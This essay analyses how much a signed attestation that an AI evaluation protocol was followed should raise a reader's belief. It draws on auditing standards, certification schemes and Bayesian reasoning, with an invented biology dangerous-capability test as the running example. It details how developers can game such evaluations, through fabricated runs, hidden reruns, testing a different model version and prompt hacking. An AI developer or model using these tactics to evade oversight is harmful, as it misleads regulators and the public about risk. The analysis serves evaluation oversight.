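# Evidential value of attestations that evaluation protocols were followed

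## What an attestation claims and what its signer can see

An attestation is a signed statement that someone followed a named procedure or that a stated fact is true. Ship surveyors, accountants, testing laboratories and the directors of listed companies all sign them. Readers usually cannot repeat the work behind an attestation, so they have to rely on the statement. How much it should change their minds depends heavily on what the signer knew, which can be much less than the wording suggests.

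In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on the subject, an attestation is the last of several steps. First, somebody tests, inspects or audits a thing against stated requirements. Somebody then reviews whether that work was adequate and what it found, and decides whether it demonstrates that the thing meets the requirements. The attestation is the statement issued after that decision. The reader sees only the statement and has to infer the earlier steps. A note to the definition adds that the assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

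It matters who signs an attestation. In self-certification, the party whose work is in question signs. In external certification, an outside party, called the certifier, signs. Electropedia, an online vocabulary for electrical engineers, advises against the term "self-certification" in its entry for *first-party attestation* because people may confuse it with the work of certification bodies. The official term is "declaration". Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts for a company and under its control still counts as the company, so the consultant is not a certifier even if they use a separate letterhead.

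Attestations have become important in artificial intelligence because developers run most of the tests on their own models, and outsiders have few ways to check them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers should therefore make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. For a test, such claims would naturally be about the evaluation protocol, the written procedure that sets out what the team tests, how, how often, and how it scores and reports the results. There is no settled way to write one. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST released for comment in early 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

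A signed statement about a test can contain two claims. The procedure claim is that the team followed the protocol. The result claim is that the reported result is correct and describes the system people actually use. Either claim can easily be true while the other is false, because a team can follow a flawed protocol exactly and get a wrong result, or skip steps and still get a correct one.

### A biology test with two signatures

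Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a language model, whether it would give a novice dangerous help in biology. Its safety team fixes a protocol before the first run. The team must test the release candidate, the version that the developer intends to release, with its trained refusals removed, since a determined user might get round them. The model must answer the same 80 questions about things that go wrong in a virology laboratory five times, and the team averages the scores. Biologists with doctorates grade the answers without knowing whether a person or the model wrote them. If the average is below 50 percent, the developer will treat the model as lacking the dangerous skill. Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards before release.

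The example is invented, but its details are ordinary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. The criteria include the exact version tested, the number of runs, the grading process, and whether the developer chose its thresholds before or after running the test.

Suppose a model scores 41 percent on an evaluation. In self-certification, the developer's head of safety signs a statement that the team followed the protocol (the procedure claim) and that the model scored 41 percent (the result claim).

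Publishing everything would be a better answer to a sceptic, but some of the questions and answers could help somebody make a weapon. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the sensitive details out of its public report, show them to an independent party, and print a statement from that party. The developer in the example hires a certifier but gives it only the protocol, a twelve-page summary of the results and the head of safety's signed statement. The certifier finds that the three documents are consistent and, without having seen any of the runs, signs a certificate that the developer evaluated the model in accordance with its protocol.

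The public now has signatures from both the developer and the certifier, but the certifier relied on documents that the developer wrote. If those documents are wrong, both attestations are wrong, so the two signatures are not independent pieces of evidence.

### How a signed statement can mislead

An attestation can be a lie. Suppose the team put the questions to the model twice and made up the other three runs, and the head of safety knows it. The certifier's twelve pages would look the same as they would after five honest runs, unless the fabrication was careless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme for grading audits of AI companies. At the lightest grade, which the paper places at the peak of current practice, auditors take the company's formal statements largely at face value and cannot detect "any intentional concealment".

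A false attestation can also be an honest mistake. The head of safety did not run the test herself. She asked the manager of the evaluation team, who asked an engineer, who believed that all five runs had finished. But one had crashed after 30 questions, and a script had filled the gap with old answers. McCaslin and colleagues think the conditions for such errors are common, because developers work to aggressive commercial schedules and many teams conduct and review the tests under intense time pressure.

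Even a careful engineer would miss some faults by looking only at the final scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them, lists several in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For instance, the computers that serve the model may run it in a compressed form or wrap each question in the wrong template, and the model then performs below its real ability. This kind of fault is especially problematic in a test of dangerous skills, because the developer is hoping for a low score and so nobody has much reason to look for the fault.

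Although a mistaken attestation harms a misled reader as much as a dishonest one, the two need different remedies. The threat of punishment may stop a liar, but it does little about a signer who sincerely believes what her colleagues told her, except perhaps to make her ask them again.

The hardest cases are those in which the statement is true. Suppose the team tests the release candidate in March, as the protocol requires. The developer then trains the model for two more weeks to make it better at chemistry homework, and releases the result in April. The claim that the team followed the procedure is still true, but the 41 percent figure describes the March version, which nobody uses.

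Something similar happened with Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren* reported that the version that took second place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers, was not the version available to the public. Meta had disclosed this in the small print, and no explicit rule of the leaderboard forbade it. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, conceded that the model's published benchmark "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

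The system in use can come to differ from the one tested even without retraining. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the developer changes the filters, tools or standing instructions around an unchanged model. They also describe "portfolio blindness", in which an audit accurately finds the flagship product well controlled but misses a riskier internal model or a version built for one customer. Readers would be wrong to treat that finding as one about the whole company.

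The team may also rerun the test until the model passes. The protocol in the example requires an average of five runs, but has no rule about repeating the whole exercise if the team dislikes the average. Suppose that, because of chance variation, the model has a one in five chance of passing any complete exercise by scoring under 50 percent. A team that does up to five independent exercises then has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass (one minus 0.8 to the fifth power). If it gets a pass, it can report only that exercise, and the report will be accurate.

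Leaderboards have the same problem in reverse, since there the developer wants a high score. An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that private testing could raise a score even when the entries were identical copies of one model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) analyzes the position of an outsider, who sees one submitted score but not how many variants the developer tried privately or how similar they were. Similar variants tend to make the same mistakes, so testing more of them adds less chance of a lucky high score. Yang and Chen used 27 variants as a reference, the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta tested privately before one release. In their scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Their method calculates how many hidden tries a published lead could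 withstand, but not how many the developer made.

Finally, the protocol may be weak. The 80 questions may be so hard that a model can fail them and still coach a novice through the steps that matter. Or the team may have put them to the model clumsily, and a patient user would get much more out of it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, raises a related concern in its report on third-party assessments, which is that questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Good reporting does not fix a weak protocol. McCaslin and colleagues note that a developer can fully meet their reporting standard with a badly flawed test, as long as the report contains enough for an outsider to notice the flaws.

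Whether a case counts as a false statement or as a true but misleading one depends partly on how strict the protocol is. If the developer's protocol had required testing the exact version released to the public and reporting every attempt, the April retraining and the hidden reruns would each have made the procedure claim false. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether the results came from a version other than the released one and whether the developer left earlier runs unreported. Because a loose protocol is easy to follow, an attestation that the developer followed it is correspondingly weak evidence.

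### What the signer may have seen

The certifier in the example saw a summary of what the developer reports having done, which is about the least a signer can see. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that documents represent intended designs and give limited insight into how things operate in practice. The usual tools don't help much either. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none cryptographically signs its results, so anyone relying on a report has to trust that the developer was honest and complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to police such agreements, rates self-reported evaluations as highly feasible but as providing "very little confidence" on their own.

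The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep every input and output, the logs of any automated grader, the model version, the settings, and an identifier for the exact code. It also advises them to tag each run as debugging, development or final. A certifier with these records could find the crashed run in the biology test, count the exercises, and compare the tested version with the released one. The certifier could not easily tell if the developer had left out a log, because a missing log looks much like a run that never took place.

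Interviews can fill some of that gap. The engineer who ran the test may mention, without thinking of it as an admission, that the team "did it again after fixing the prompts". At the second of the four grades that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would interview staff across safety, security, policy and product to learn how people make decisions in practice rather than on paper. The answers still come from people with a stake in the outcome, but the certifier picks the questions and can compare one person's account with another's.

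A certifier may also rerun all or part of the test. This is a large improvement because it gives the certifier its first evidence that the developer did not write. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often exposes errors in how the developer carried out the original test, which a review of methods on paper "cannot catch". A rerun is hard to arrange because the certifier needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. It also provides evidence mainly about the result claim. If the certifier gets 42 percent, that supports the reported 41 well, but the biologists may still have known whose answers they were grading in the original test. If it gets 55, the developer's team may have skipped steps, or the model's score may just vary from one test to the next.

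At the top of the scale, the certifier's staff watch the team run and grade the test, either in person or through live access to the systems. This is the only level at which the signer of a procedure claim has witnessed the procedure. Even then, the signer does not see what happens outside the observed session, such as a rehearsal the week before.

Each step up requires more money and access. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lightest grade, $1 million or more for one that reruns a sample of the developer's tests, and several million dollars a year for continuous access. In January 2026 they judged the two deepest grades not yet feasible. A higher step does not always include the lower ones, since a certifier can rerun a test without opening the original logs. The scale applies to insiders too, since the head of safety, who signed first and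 whose word the certifier relied on, may have read only the summary.

The certificate may not show any of this. A certifier who read twelve pages and one who sat through all five runs can sign the same sentence, and both probably will if the team followed the protocol. The signature's value therefore depends on how often people sign the statement when the team did not follow the protocol, so we need evidence of that frequency.

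## What auditing standards let a signed statement prove

Accountants have detailed rules about what an outsider must do before signing a statement about somebody else's work. The rules define what each form of wording should mean, so a reader who knows them can often tell a strong certificate from a weak one. However, they don't show how often people break them.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing rules that most countries use or adapt. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on anything other than past financial figures, so in principle it could cover a test of an AI model. A certifier that isn't an accountant can claim to have followed this standard only if it meets ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants.

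### Who measures, and against what

In an attestation engagement, one party measures something against stated criteria. A second party, the practitioner, then gathers evidence and concludes whether the measurement is right. The responsible party is the one that answers for the thing measured. In the biology example, the developer is the responsible party and also does the measuring, while the certifier is the practitioner. If the certifier itself put the 80 questions to the model, the work would be a direct engagement. The US has a version of this called a direct examination. A company that buys one need not measure anything or sign a claim about the result, but it must still acknowledge responsibility for the subject matter (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020).

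Keeping the roles apart stops the developer and the certifier from relying on each other. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, has kept an older version of the US attestation rules, *AT Section 101*. *AT Section 101* forbids the responsible party to base its claim solely on the practitioner's work, so the developer could not claim that its team followed the protocol just because the certifier found that it did. In the example, the certifier relies on the developer instead, which the rules on evidence also forbid.

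In the example, the criteria are the developer's protocol. Before accepting the job, the certifier would have to decide whether the protocol is suitable, which the IAASB defines as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The PCAOB describes complete criteria as ones that omit no factor that would alter the conclusion. The developer's protocol is arguably incomplete, because it has no rule about repeating the whole exercise. A careful certifier would ask the developer to add one or turn the job down.

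Readers must also have access to the criteria. If only some people do, the PCAOB restricts the report to those people. A developer that kept its whole protocol secret therefore could not publish a certificate under these rules, but it might be able to if it published the protocol and withheld only the questions.

Criteria can pass all these checks and still be poor. A certifier with no background in virology may well accept 80 questions that measure the wrong skill. It can hire a virologist, but it must then assess the expert's competence and interests, and it alone remains responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on using outside experts, effective for assurance engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

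### What counts as enough evidence

Auditors rank evidence partly by its source. The best-known ranking is in ISA 500, the international standard on evidence in audits of accounts, and IAASB repeats most of it for other kinds of assurance. Evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and inside evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. The practitioner's direct observation is more reliable than someone else's report. A document, especially one written at the time, is more reliable than a later oral account. ISA 500 adds that originals are more reliable than copies. These generalizations all have exceptions. For example, an outsider who knows little or has a stake in the outcome may be a worse source than a good internal record.

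By this ranking, the best evidence in the biology example would be a rerun by the certifier, although a rerun mainly supports the result claim. The original logs come next, and they are stronger evidence if the engineers cannot edit them. The twelve-page summary is weaker because the developer's staff wrote it afterwards. Practitioners get more assurance from consistent evidence of different kinds or from different sources, but the summary and the head of safety's statement both came from the developer.

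The head of safety's statement is what auditors call a written representation. ISA 580, the standard on such statements in audits of accounts, makes them compulsory. The IAASB's standard for other assurance work also requires the practitioner to ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. Under both standards, these statements are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. Even a reliable one does not entitle the practitioner to do less of the other work.

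Auditing standards require a signed representation but give it little weight as evidence, partly because a refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. If the head of safety knew that the team had made up three of the five runs, she might refuse to sign, which would alert the certifier that something may be wrong. Under ISA 580, an auditor whose client will not sign the basic representations must disclaim an opinion, which means stating that the auditor cannot give one. The practitioner must also consider whether the signer is likely to be well informed. The head of safety did not run the test herself, so a certifier who asked about this would have had reason to go to the engineer.

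Under IAASB's rules, a practitioner also faces a scope limitation when it cannot get enough good evidence, for example because a physical process it needed to observe took place before the engagement. The practitioner may look for another way to get the same evidence. If there is none, it must qualify its conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw. For the biology test, logs that nobody could alter might well substitute for watching the five runs. They would not show whether the biologists knew whose answers they were grading, since a colleague could have told them. The certifier might therefore have to conclude that the developer followed its protocol "except for" the possible effects of a failure in the blind grading.

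The certifier in the example had a worse problem, because the developer gave it only three documents. A practitioner may not accept an assurance engagement if they believe the client's limits will result in a disclaimer, unless the law requires them to accept. Under this standard, the certifier should have refused the job.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

If the evidence is sufficient, the practitioner can give one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance requires the practitioner to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". Limited assurance allows a higher risk, but the work must still be likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". The IAASB attaches no number to either level and leaves both to professional judgment, so readers cannot derive a probability from the report.

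A reasonable assurance conclusion is a positive statement, such as the model sentence "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For the biology test, the certifier would state that, in its opinion, the developer had followed the protocol in all material respects. A reader could infer that the certifier had identified where the test was most likely to have gone wrong, checked the relevant controls rather than just asking staff about them, and weighed the evidence for and against the claim. The certifier would probably have opened the logs and found the crashed run. Because the opinion covers only "material respects", the developer could still have departed from the protocol in ways the certifier considered too small to matter.

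A limited assurance conclusion is worded as a double negative. The certifier states that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the developer did not follow the protocol. The certifier might have questioned the staff, compared the five scores for anything odd, and perhaps opened a log or two. If something had looked wrong, it would have had to investigate further. But the old answers that a script pasted into the crashed run might well have produced an ordinary score, giving the certifier no reason to investigate. The reader can infer only that any problem was not obvious in a fairly quick check.

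The US standards use other names for the same two levels. An examination gives reasonable assurance, the same level as an audit of accounts, and a review gives limited assurance. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) describes a draft revision of both, which reaffirms that asking questions alone is not enough, even for a review. GAO's *Chapter 7*, part of the US government's auditing standards, cautions people who commission reviews that the auditors will not do enough work to make the kind of recommendations that other engagements produce.

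IAASB requires every report to include an informative summary of the work, which helps readers tell a thorough certifier from a cursory one. A limited assurance report must also state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Its summary is ordinarily more detailed than the one in a reasonable assurance report, because "nothing has come to our attention" means little to a reader who does not know how hard the practitioner looked. IAASB also warns that vague wording, such as a claim to have done the work "by reference to ISAE 3000", may mislead readers about whether the practitioner complied with the standard.

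A practitioner has no duty to do further work after the date of the report, and a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement. A reasonable assurance report signed in March would therefore be no evidence about a model that the developer kept training until April.

The certificate in the example is worded far too strongly by these rules. It uses the positive form that goes with reasonable assurance, but the evidence behind it would not support even limited assurance. The certifier may not have broken any rule, because it never claimed to follow a standard, and this is a reason to be wary of certificates that don't name one.

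### Agreed-upon procedures

A practitioner can also report findings without giving an opinion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, under IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner carries out a list of checks agreed with the client and reports what it did and found. Readers draw their own conclusions. The findings must be factual enough that another practitioner making the same checks would get an equivalent result. The practitioner does not vouch for the choice of checks, but it must refuse the job if it knows they are wrong for the purpose, for instance because somebody chose them to bias readers.

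The sample report in the standard is about a company's purchasing. The practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts from management and identifies 37 worth more than $25,000. The practitioner finds that at least three approved contractors bid for each of the 37, and that the company paid the amount stated in each contract, to within $100. These findings are precise and easy to check, but none of the procedures looks for contracts that management may have left off the list.

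For the biology test, the certifier might report that it obtained five log files from the developer, that each contained 80 graded answers, that the model identifier in each file matched the released model, and that the average score was 41 percent. A reader could be fairly confident of every item. Comparing the identifiers would catch the April retraining, which an opinion on whether the team followed the protocol could miss. The checks would not reveal a sixth log that the developer withheld. They would also miss the crashed run, since its file does contain 80 answers, unless someone had added a check on when the model gave them. The certifier must state in the report that further procedures might have revealed other matters, but it need not suggest which ones.

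This kind of report is most useful to people who know what to ask for. PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, from the older US rules, restricts the report's use to the parties who agreed on the procedures. The IAASB standard lets the practitioner decide whether to restrict the report, so members of the public may read a list of clean findings without noticing which checks are missing. The international code of ethics for accountants does not require independence for this work, but the report must disclose whether any independence requirements applied. The IAASB lists "we certify" and "we verify" among the phrases that may mislead in such a report, because they imply an opinion the practitioner has not given.

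### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

AI developers that sell access to their models over the internet often show customers a SOC 2 report. The report comes from an examination under the US attestation standards, so it gives reasonable assurance, but it covers the company's controls over the system that delivers the service. It always covers security controls, and the company can add those for availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately.

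In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether, as of a single date, management's description of the system is fair and the controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and their results.

Suppose the developer in the example has a rule that only two administrators can alter evaluation logs, and its SOC 2 report covers that rule. A reader could infer from a Type 1 report dated March 1 that the rule existed that day and would work if followed. A reader of a Type 2 report for the six months to the end of March could infer that the auditor had tested the rule in use, and could look up any exceptions. That would make the logs better evidence, since internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work. The report would not be evidence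 that the team ran the biology test five times or that the model scored 41 percent. Many SOC 2 reports would not help even with the logs, because a company may leave its research computers out of scope.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, relates even less directly to test results. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to govern its AI work. The organization must assess risks, consider how its AI systems affect people, audit itself and have its top managers review how the management system is working. One of the standard's controls covers testing, but the organization defines the tests and the criteria for using them.

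An outside body audits the management system and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for such bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. This should make it harder for a certifier with no understanding of AI to issue certificates, but the certificates are still about the management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to put the certification mark on laboratory test reports, where readers might take it as an endorsement of the results.

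If the developer in the example held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a reader could infer that it had a process for deciding which tests to run, that someone was responsible for them, and that outside auditors had sampled records of the process in use. Those samples might not have included the biology test. The developer could hold the same certificate if the model had scored 55 percent, or if the developer had assessed the risk as low and never run the test.

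### Power's critique of auditing

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, criticized this way of checking in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could not redo all that work and often lacked the expertise to judge it, so they checked the organization's own systems of control, which Power called the "control of control". This gave organizations a reason to build systems that were easy to audit. In some, the paperwork came to have little connection to the work, while in others people changed the work itself to produce the right records. Power also argued that nobody has a good independent measure of what audits achieve, so after a scandal people tend to call for more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing works.

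In the example, the developer could have a clean Type 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a signed protocol, all of them accurate, even if nobody outside the company had read any of the model's answers.

In audits of accounts, ISA 330, the standard on responding to risk, requires auditors to test every material type of transaction and balance for errors in the figures themselves, however good the controls appear. Tests of controls can reduce that work but cannot replace it. Some facts, however, cannot be established from the finished product. When other procedures cannot provide enough evidence alone, IAASB requires practitioners who give reasonable assurance to test the controls. Whether grading was blind is one such fact, because a grade of "correct" looks the same whether or not the biologist knew who had written the answer. The certifier's best option may therefore be to test the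 software that removed the names, and dismissing that test as paperwork would leave the blinding unchecked.

The reply works well in principle for an engagement whose subject is the test itself, although inspectors who reopen finished audits often find that the auditors did too little of the required testing. It does not work for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because they cover only the controls or the management system, and no rule requires the auditor to examine the test results as well. Power's critique applies to them almost unchanged if readers take them as evidence about a model. The standards also give no grounds for rejecting his complaint that nobody measures what audits achieve, since they set out what auditors should do and contain no data on how often a signed conclusion is right.

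## Theory: how much a signature should change a reader's belief

Nobody has good general figures for how often people sign false statements that a procedure was followed. A reader can still use probability theory to work out which figures matter and what follows from a guess about them.

Let F stand for "the team followed the protocol" and A for "somebody signed a statement that it did". Bayes' theorem gives the probability of F after a signature as P(A|F) × P(F) / P(A), and the probability of "not F" as P(A|not F) × P(not F) / P(A). Dividing the first by the second removes P(A) and leaves

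odds of F after the signature = odds of F before it × P(A|F) / P(A|not F).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often people sign when the team followed the protocol with how often they sign when it didn't. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) calls it a valid measure of the value of evidence because a higher ratio always means a larger rise in belief. A ratio of 1 means the signature has no value as evidence.

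### Signatures and refusals

Suppose a reader of the biology report is 80 percent confident that the team followed its protocol, which is odds of 4 to 1. The head of safety signs 98 percent of the time when the team followed the protocol, and still signs 90 percent of the time when it didn't, because she usually doesn't know that anything went wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Her signature therefore raises the odds to 4.36 to 1 and the reader's confidence from 80 to about 81 percent.

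If she has to open the logs before signing, and this halves the second figure to 45 percent, the ratio doubles to 2.18 and the reader ends up about 90 percent confident.

A refusal changes the reader's belief much more than a signature does. In the first case, the signer declines 2 percent of the time if the team followed the protocol and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. That ratio of one fifth cuts the odds to 0.8 to 1 and the reader's confidence to 44 percent. A reader cannot expect in advance to become more confident on average. Since the signer signs about 96 percent of the time, large falls from the rare refusals must balance the small rises from signatures.

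| Chance of a signature if the team did not follow the protocol | Confidence after a signature | Confidence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 44% |
| 45% | 90% | 13% |
| 4% | 99% | 8% |

In the last row, a reader who starts at 80 percent confidence can reach 99 percent only if the signer would sign no more than about one false statement in 25. Making her more willing to sign true statements would hardly help, since she already signs nearly all of them.

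But readers rarely see a refusal, because a developer that cannot get a signature can publish its results without one and look just like a developer that never asked. This is a reason to make the statement compulsory, so that its absence is informative. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, derived likelihood ratios for many kinds of courtroom evidence and found that a witness's silence can, given other facts, justify a larger change of belief than specific testimony would.

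They also separated how well a witness could observe an event from how much the witness wanted to report it. Testimony from a poor observer who is reluctant to testify can be as valuable as testimony from a good observer who is eager to. The head of safety has strong reasons to want the release to go ahead, so her signature is weaker evidence than one from someone reluctant to sign. This holds even if she never lies, because her eagerness means she needs less evidence before signing.

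A second signature should raise a reader's belief only if it adds information to the first. If two signers each had a likelihood ratio of 2.18 and made their mistakes independently, the reader could multiply the ratios and reach 95 percent. But if the certifier signs whenever the head of safety has signed, the second ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 90 percent. In a study by Schum and Martin, people double-counted redundant witnesses when they weighed a large body of testimony in their heads, but not when they judged the same evidence in small steps.

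### The limit on a certifier who sees only documents

Even a careful certifier who works only from documents cannot react to a difference that isn't in them. Let D be everything the certifier sees, and let s(d) be the probability that the certifier signs after seeing a particular set of documents d. Given this limit, assume that s(d) is the same whether or not the team followed the protocol, so the signature depends on F only through D.

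For each possible d, take the ratio P(d|F) / P(d|not F), and call the largest of these ratios L. By definition, for every d,

P(d|F) ≤ L × P(d|not F).

Multiply both sides by s(d) and add up over all possible documents. The left side becomes P(A|F) and the right side becomes L × P(A|not F). Therefore

P(A|F) / P(A|not F) ≤ L.

The certificate can never be stronger evidence than the most convincing documents the certifier might have received. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data, including reading it and deciding whether to sign, cannot move two probability distributions further apart. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove this in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* for a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, one of which is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

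Suppose developers' files come in three kinds. Detailed files, with time stamps and graders' notes, come from 30 percent of teams that followed the protocol and 10 percent of teams that didn't. Ordinary files come from 68 percent and 80 percent, and visibly flawed ones from 2 percent and 10 percent. A certifier who rejects only the flawed files signs for 98 percent of the teams that followed the protocol and 90 percent of those that didn't, so the ratio is again 1.09 and the reader is 81 percent confident. A certifier who accepts only detailed files reaches the largest possible ratio, 3, and raises the reader's confidence to 92 percent, but turns away 70 percent of the teams that followed the protocol.

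The proof holds for a certifier of any character or skill, because s(d) can be any signing policy. Honesty and expertise do matter below the limit. An honest certifier won't sign for the flawed files, and a virologist may spot an implausible pattern of scores that an accountant would miss. But even a virologist can't tell a made-up summary from an identical honest one.

The limit is also likely to get worse over time when the developer writes the documents. Once teams learn that detailed files earn certificates, those that skip parts of the protocol will start producing detailed files too, and the ratio of 3 will fall towards 1. Files that are hard to fake should stay informative for longer. When the problem is a mistake, almost any raw records should too, because a team that doesn't know about its crashed run has no reason to alter the time stamps.

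A certifier can get past a particular limit by gathering more evidence. An interview with the engineer or a rerun of the test becomes part of D and may raise L a lot. The assumption behind the proof can also fail. A certifier who has worked with the developer for years may know things about it that aren't in the files. And if teams that cut corners tend to avoid certifiers, the existence of a certificate is some evidence for F, although that evidence comes from the developer's decision to hire a certifier and would exist even if the certifier never opened the file.

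The same reasoning applies to the chain inside the company, where the engineer told the manager, who told the head of safety. If each person relies only on the one before, information can be lost at each step but not added. Schum and Martin found that under this condition a chain of inference is no stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is, so a meticulous final certifier cannot make up for a careless engineer.

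### When the procedure claim is true and the result is wrong

The calculation so far concerns the claim that the procedure was followed. A reader who is certain of that claim may still have learned little about the model, as hidden reruns show.

Suppose a model without the dangerous skill passes any one exercise 90 percent of the time, and a model with the skill passes 20 percent of the time by luck. A pass on a single exercise is then 4.5 times as likely from a model without the skill, so a reader who starts at even odds should become 82 percent confident that the model lacks it. If the team could try five times and report the first pass, a model with the skill would pass 67 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, and a model without it would almost certainly pass. The ratio would fall to about 1.5 and the reader's confidence to 60 percent. The attestation is true in both cases,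 and a certifier who watched the successful exercise could sign it in good faith.

If the report disclosed that the model had failed twice and passed on the third attempt, the ratio would be about 0.07, and the reader should be only 7 percent confident that the model lacks the skill. The same passing score would then be strong evidence of danger.

These figures assume that chance affects each exercise separately. If the model gives nearly the same answers every time, the team gains little from repeating the exercise unless it varies something. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten variants in private raised the best score by about 100 points. Varying the wording of the instructions can be enough. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published benchmark scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with the scores the same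 models got under a range of plausible prompts. Most models had a published score above the median of their scores under those prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and notes that it breaks no submission rule and need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers some evidence against gaming by developers. It estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers publish scores and once from benchmarks on which they don't. Gaming should make models look better on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. I expect this comparison would catch large, widespread inflation, but it could easily miss the modest gains from a favourable prompt. It also concerns benchmarks on which developers want to do well.

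### When following the protocol pays

A threat of punishment, unlike a check, makes teams more likely to follow the protocol, so even before seeing a signature, a reader can be more confident that they did.

Suppose that doing two runs and making up the other three would save the developer $200,000 in staff time and delay. A developer that cares only about money will do all five runs if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

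The penalty has to exceed $4 million if the chance of detection is 5 percent, but only $400,000 if it is 50 percent. False alarms weaken the threat, because a developer that might be penalized anyway has less reason to follow the protocol. The certifier who rejects only flawed files catches 10 percent of the teams that broke the protocol but also rejects 2 percent of those that followed it. Breaking the protocol therefore raises a team's chance of rejection by only 8 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million, compared with $2 million if there were no false alarms.

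The penalty can include more than a fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an AI company that must remove the influence of certain data from a trained model, and an auditor who decides how thoroughly to check. A company that fails the audit pays a fine and has to do the removal properly, which makes its model less useful. For the biology test, the equivalent would be repeating all five runs under supervision, which would delay the release.

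If the penalties are severe enough, a reader might be 95 percent confident in the procedure claim before seeing the signature. The weak signature, with a ratio of 1.09, would barely change that figure. The reader would still have good reason to believe the claim, because the penalties and the chance of getting caught deter lies, though not honest mistakes.

Raising the penalty can also fail to reduce cheating if the auditor responds by auditing less. Suppose an audit always detects cheating, and the penalty is $1 million. Auditing 20 percent of developers is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the penalty doubles, 10 percent is enough, and an auditor who pays for each audit will do fewer. If an audit costs the auditor $50,000 and catching a cheat is worth $500,000 to it, auditing is worthwhile only when at least 10 percent of developers cheat. Cheating therefore settles at 10 percent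 whatever the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the idea to one AI model auditing another, calls this the "paradox of penalties". Reducing cheating requires making audits cheaper or giving the auditor more to gain from catching it. The paradox disappears if a rule fixes the audit rate in advance, because doubling the penalty then doubles the expected penalty for cheating.

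### Certifiers whose clients pay them

The auditor in that game gains from finding cheats. A commercial certifier often has the opposite incentive, because the company it examines is also its customer. Economists have modelled this situation in several ways, and their conclusions depend heavily on whether the certifier can lie.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. A certifier can discover the quality, and it commits in advance to a rule about what it will reveal. Lizzeri showed that in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

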